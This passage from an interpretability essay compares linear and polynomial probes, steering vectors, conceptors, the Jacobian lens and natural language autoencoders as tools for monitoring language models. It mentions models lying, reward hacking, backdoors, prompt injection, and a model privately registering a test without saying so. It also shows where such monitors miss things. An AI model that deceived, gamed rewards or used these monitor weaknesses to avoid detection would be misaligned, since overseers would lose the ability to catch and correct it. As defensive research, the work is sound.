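outputs 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. A linear probe on this output gets every case right. More generally, if a model uses a concept to decide what to do, some layer may well have a direction for it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and probes that detect it in real time.

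The reply holds only if the model needs the combined concept. To lie, a model has to choose an answer, but it may not need a separate feature for "my answer differs from my belief". If the model never compares its answer with its belief, the monitor has to make that comparison. The comparison might also appear only in a late layer, so a probe on an earlier layer would miss it.

### Polynomial classifiers for harmful prompts

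Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested whether products improve a practical monitor. Their classifier starts with a linear probe and adds terms of degree two to five:

b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ.

Here z is the average activation over all the tokens in a prompt, *k* runs from 2 to 5, and each degree has 64 learned directions uₖᵣ with weights λₖᵣ. The degree-two part is a quadratic form with rank at most 64. This limit keeps the classifier small, since activations in the largest Gemma model tested have 5,376 entries, which form about 14.5 million distinct pairwise products.

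Training adds one degree at a time and freezes the earlier ones, so an operator can stop after any degree. Stopping after the first gives exactly the original linear probe.

The researchers trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to fool a classifier. The table gives F1 scores on the test set. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, and 100 is perfect:

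| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Small neural network | Degree five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The degree-five classifier beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points on the test set. The gains were somewhat larger on held-out prompts from the training set, at 0.5 to 2.1 points. For Qwen, the gain fell from 1.85 points on those prompts to 0.04 on the test set. Every method scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on the held-out prompts, so the change of data affected scores far more than the choice of probe.

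The polynomial scored higher on some other datasets. With Gemma, its F1 score on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, was 57.7, compared with 46.3 for the linear probe, and it wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts instead of 12.5%. A multi-layer neural network scored 53.0, achieving more than half of the F1 gain without polynomials. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, F1 rose from 66.3 to 69.0. On 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, the linear probe already caught 99%, and the polynomial caught all 200.

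Oldfield and colleagues also report accuracy gains of almost 10 percentage points for harmful prompts about private information and for those about stereotypes and discrimination. These are the largest gains among many categories in a fairly small test set, so they may overstate the benefit.

The higher-degree terms add little computation compared with running the language model. For one layer of Gemma, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and an F1 score of 86.9, the quadratic probe has 344,129 and scores 87.8, and the full polynomial has about 1.38 million and scores 88.5. A monitor can avoid most of the added computation by using the higher degrees only when the lower ones are uncertain. With suitable thresholds, this approach often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

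### Limits of the comparison

For Qwen, the linear probe beat the quadratic one and practically tied with the polynomial. Choosing a better layer can also help as much as adding product terms. In Llama-3.2-3B, moving the linear probe from layer 16 to layer 12 raised its test score from 83.2 to 84.6, slightly above the polynomial's score at layer 16. Layer 12 also scored better on held-out training prompts, so a developer could have chosen it without seeing the test set. At layer 12, the polynomial beat the linear probe by less than 0.2 points.

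Small neural networks also improved on the linear probe in three of the four models, so the polynomial's better scores are not evidence that models represent harmfulness as a product. The polynomial's weights don't reveal a simple interaction either. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the total score up to degree two was 18.11, but the leading neuron pairs the researchers highlight contributed 0.005 each. They acknowledge that these combinations are dense and hard for people to read.

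Harmful requests are not the best test of the sign-agreement problem, because language models probably have features for harmful topics and intentions. Averaging over tokens also removes much of the relational information. For example, two tokens with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same average, (½, ½), as two tokens with (1, 1) and (0, 0), so no classifier of any degree can tell from the average whether the features occurred together. A monitor for relations needs to compare individual tokens.

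### Propositional probes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built a monitor that extracts propositions from a model's activations. Ordinary probes first identify names and attributes at individual tokens. A bilinear score xᵀBy then measures whether two tokens with activations x and y belong together. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method recovers the propositions that Greg works as a nurse and Laura works as a physicist.

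A monitor that only adds a score for each name to a score for each job cannot rank both correct pairs above the incorrect ones, because the two correct pairs' scores have the same sum as the two incorrect pairs' scores. The bilinear score compares the two tokens' binding IDs, so the monitor needs a product even if the model stores those IDs by addition.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found that the probes could recover what a text said when the model's answer contradicted it, in tests with prompt injections, planted backdoors and gender bias. Dai and colleagues describe an example of gender bias in which the text implies that a CEO is female but a stereotype suggests a man. A monitor could compare the recovered propositions with the model's answer and flag a contradiction.

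This comparison is useful, but it does not require the model to have a general representation of honesty, and the probes cover only a limited set of predicates and attributes. The probes may also be faithful partly because of the architecture. In a model that reads from left to right, activations in the text cannot depend on a question or instruction that comes later. If the bias arises only when the model answers, it cannot affect those earlier activations.

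### Adding a vector to a quadratic feature

Products affect steering in a different way. For a linear feature w·x, adding a vector v always changes the value by w·v, whatever the input. Now take a quadratic feature q(x) = xᵀQx, with Q symmetric. Multiplying out gives

q(x + v) − q(x) = 2vᵀQx + vᵀQv.

The last term, vᵀQv, is the same for every input, but 2vᵀQx depends on x unless Qv is zero. If Qv is zero, both terms vanish and the vector has no effect. So no fixed vector can raise a quadratic feature by the same nonzero amount on every possible input.

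In the honesty example, q(x) = x₁x₂. Adding v = (0, 2), which pushes the model towards asserting a statement, changes q by 2x₁:

| Before | After | x₁x₂ before | x₁x₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) | −1 | −3 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The vector makes the model more honest about statements it believes and less honest about statements it doesn't. If each change has size 2 and the model believes 80% of the statements in a test, the average change is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Judging by the average, steering seems to work, although it makes the model less honest about one statement in five.

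A stronger push can overcome the dependence on x. Adding (3, 3) makes x₁x₂ positive in all four cases, because the term vᵀQv is quadratic in v and becomes larger than the other term. But it does so by making both features positive, so the model loses the information about which statements are false, treats every statement as true and asserts it.

The targeted edits in GPT-OSS avoided this difficulty because the researchers knew the structure of each sentence and chose the vectors to fit it, whereas ordinary steering uses the same vector for every prompt.

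### Why steering vectors are unreliable

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted in February 2026), Braun investigated why steering works for some behaviours and not others. Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. Earlier studies had found that such vectors often help on average but have no effect or the opposite effect on some prompts.

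Two measurements predicted how reliable steering would be. It worked better when the differences between individual pairs of answers pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering direction.

A sign-agreement feature would fail both tests. Changing a lie into an honest answer adds (0, 2) when the model believes the statement and (0, −2) when it does not. These differences have a cosine of −1 and average to zero when there are equal numbers of each, so there is no steering vector. Honest and lying examples also have the same average activation, so the difference between the averages cannot be used to separate them.

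Braun concludes that a single direction is often a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that products are the cause. The differences between pairs would also disagree if half of the pairs differed along one direction and half along a perpendicular one, perhaps because the questions mix two behaviours. In that case the representation would still be additive, and two steering vectors might be enough. Showing that a behaviour is quadratic would require using the term 2vᵀQx to predict which prompts respond in the wrong direction.

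The thesis also compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute the vectors. The seven versions gave different directions for the same behaviour but worked about equally well, and the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer with all of them. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a concept has a unique direction. A feature's connections to later parts of the model may matter too. A note in the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that these connections predict whether the feature will steer behaviour.

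### Steering with a matrix

A fixed steering matrix can work where a fixed steering vector fails. In the honesty example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁), so the answer follows the belief in all four cases. This is equivalent to adding the vector (0, x₁ − x₂), which changes with the input. The edit is linear in the activation, and the activation is still an ordinary vector, so the success of a steering matrix is not evidence that the model stores matrices.

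*Conceptors*, which Herbert Jaeger introduced for recurrent networks, offer a way to calculate a steering matrix from examples. Let R be the average of xxᵀ over activations that show the desired pattern. The conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and α sets how selective the filter is. Along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue λ, C multiplies the activation by λ/(λ + α⁻²). Directions in which the examples vary a lot pass through almost unchanged, and other directions shrink.

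For the honest cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1), R has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Its eigenvalue is 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). With α⁻² = 0.5, the conceptor keeps 80% of the first direction and removes the second:

| Activation | After the conceptor | x₁x₂ before | x₁x₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) | −0.5 | 0.04 |
| (−1, 0.5) | (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.5 | 0.04 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |

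The same matrix moves the first two activations in opposite directions, as required, even though the examples have no average difference usable as a steering vector. However, it also makes the activations much smaller and cannot resolve an exact disagreement such as (1, −1). The hand-built matrix that copies x₁ avoids both problems because it specifies which feature should follow the other.

In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024), Postmus and Abreu report that conceptors steered language models better than added vectors on several tasks. They also combined conceptors using logical operations, which worked better for some combined goals than adding several steering vectors. The conceptor for "not C", for example, is I − C, which in the case above keeps 20% of the component along (1, 1) and all of the component along (1, −1).

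These results support using matrices for steering, but they have more than one explanation. A matrix contains far more numbers than a vector, and a conceptor may help just by filtering out irrelevant variation. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) describes conceptors as "bipolar" filters, which follows from their formula because xxᵀ is the same for x and −x. If opposite ends of a direction mean "cheerful" and "gloomy", and activations are centred on zero, a conceptor built from cheerful texts keeps both. Adding a vector works better in this case because its sign determines which end the activations move toward.

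### What a list of concepts leaves out

Audits often begin with a list of the features active in a model. The sentences "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model" both contain the concepts *model*, *user* and *deceive*, so an auditor who sees only these three labels cannot tell which sentence the audited model represents.

In *A Bag of Concepts*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested the *Jacobian lens* for this problem. Anthropic researchers introduced this method in July 2026. The lens gives each token a direction that, on average, raises the model's score for that token. It can then describe an activation as a short list of words. Dawlah's group kept up to 16 words per activation and called the part of the activation these words account for *J-space*.

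They wrote 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied both who did what and the order in which the people appeared. Linear probes then had to identify a person's role from the activation at the end of the sentence. Chance is 0.50:

| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Activation without J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
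| J-space | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |

The probes could therefore find the roles in the activations, but hardly at all in J-space, the part that the lens translates into words. Probes on J-space scored slightly below those on a random subspace of the same rank. A quadratic probe on J-space did no better, scoring 0.52 at the person's own token in Qwen and 0.45 in the smaller Gemma model. There is thus no sign that J-space contained the missing information as a product that a linear probe could not detect.

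The 0.98 scores are for pairs of people that also appeared in the probes' training data. When probes were trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy on the full activation at the end of the sentence fell to 0.28, well below chance. The probes had therefore not learned a general direction for "the person who acts". They may have learned something closer to "doctor as agent", as in the account based on atomic pair features.

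It would also be too strong to say that J-space has nothing to do with binding. When the researchers removed its ten most active directions at the person's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy at naming who did what fell from 0.990 to 0.740. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect, and the model could still recall which person matched a professional description. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to binding. (Attempts to steer the roles are hard to interpret, because a separate check of the editing method failed in all three models.)

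A sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary need not have the same blind spot as the Jacobian lens. If it has separate atoms for "user as deceiver" and "user as victim", the list of active atoms preserves the relation, but the labels might still lose it. An automatic labelling system that sees many texts about users could call both atoms "user", and echo features would create such duplicates. Auditors could check by running two versions of a sentence, one with the user as deceiver and one with the user as victim, and comparing the active atoms rather than their labels. If nothing changes, the dictionary has lost the relation, but if different atoms with the same label are active, only the labels have lost it.

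### Feature dictionaries in current safety work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. The team had earlier published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Anthropic has continued to develop sparse autoencoders, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them "a valuable tool" and describes a variant for whole turns of a conversation.

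In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can do without learned dictionaries because a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks, and that researchers misread much of the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata reports that in one family of image models, ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If this holds for language models, it would remove the uncertainty about which dictionary is right but leave the problem with relations, because a list of active neurons labelled "user" and "deceive" is ambiguous in the same way.

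Simple linear methods are also still improving. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduces the J++ lens, an improved Jacobian lens. Its developers sorted activations into clusters, calculated a linear map for each cluster, and used learned weights to combine the maps into one per layer, so the lens is still linear. The weights mostly served to discard clusters that gave poor readouts. Removing this noise was enough for the lens to reveal intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier lenses.

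Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives less priority to fully explaining a network's mechanisms and more to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Fully explaining the mechanisms has been difficult, whereas translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools of this kind, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

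*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-documented example, the *natural language autoencoder*, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors with this tool did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

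Unlike a list of concepts, a sentence can state who is deceiving whom. The translator is also a full language model, so it can combine features in ways that a linear probe cannot. But a fluent sentence has to fill each role even if the translator has found only the concepts, so the roles it states may be wrong. Training may do little to correct these errors if the roles account for a small part of the activation, because getting them wrong barely worsens the reconstruction. Dawlah and colleagues propose running their role test on natural language autoencoders, which would show whether the descriptions change when only the roles change.
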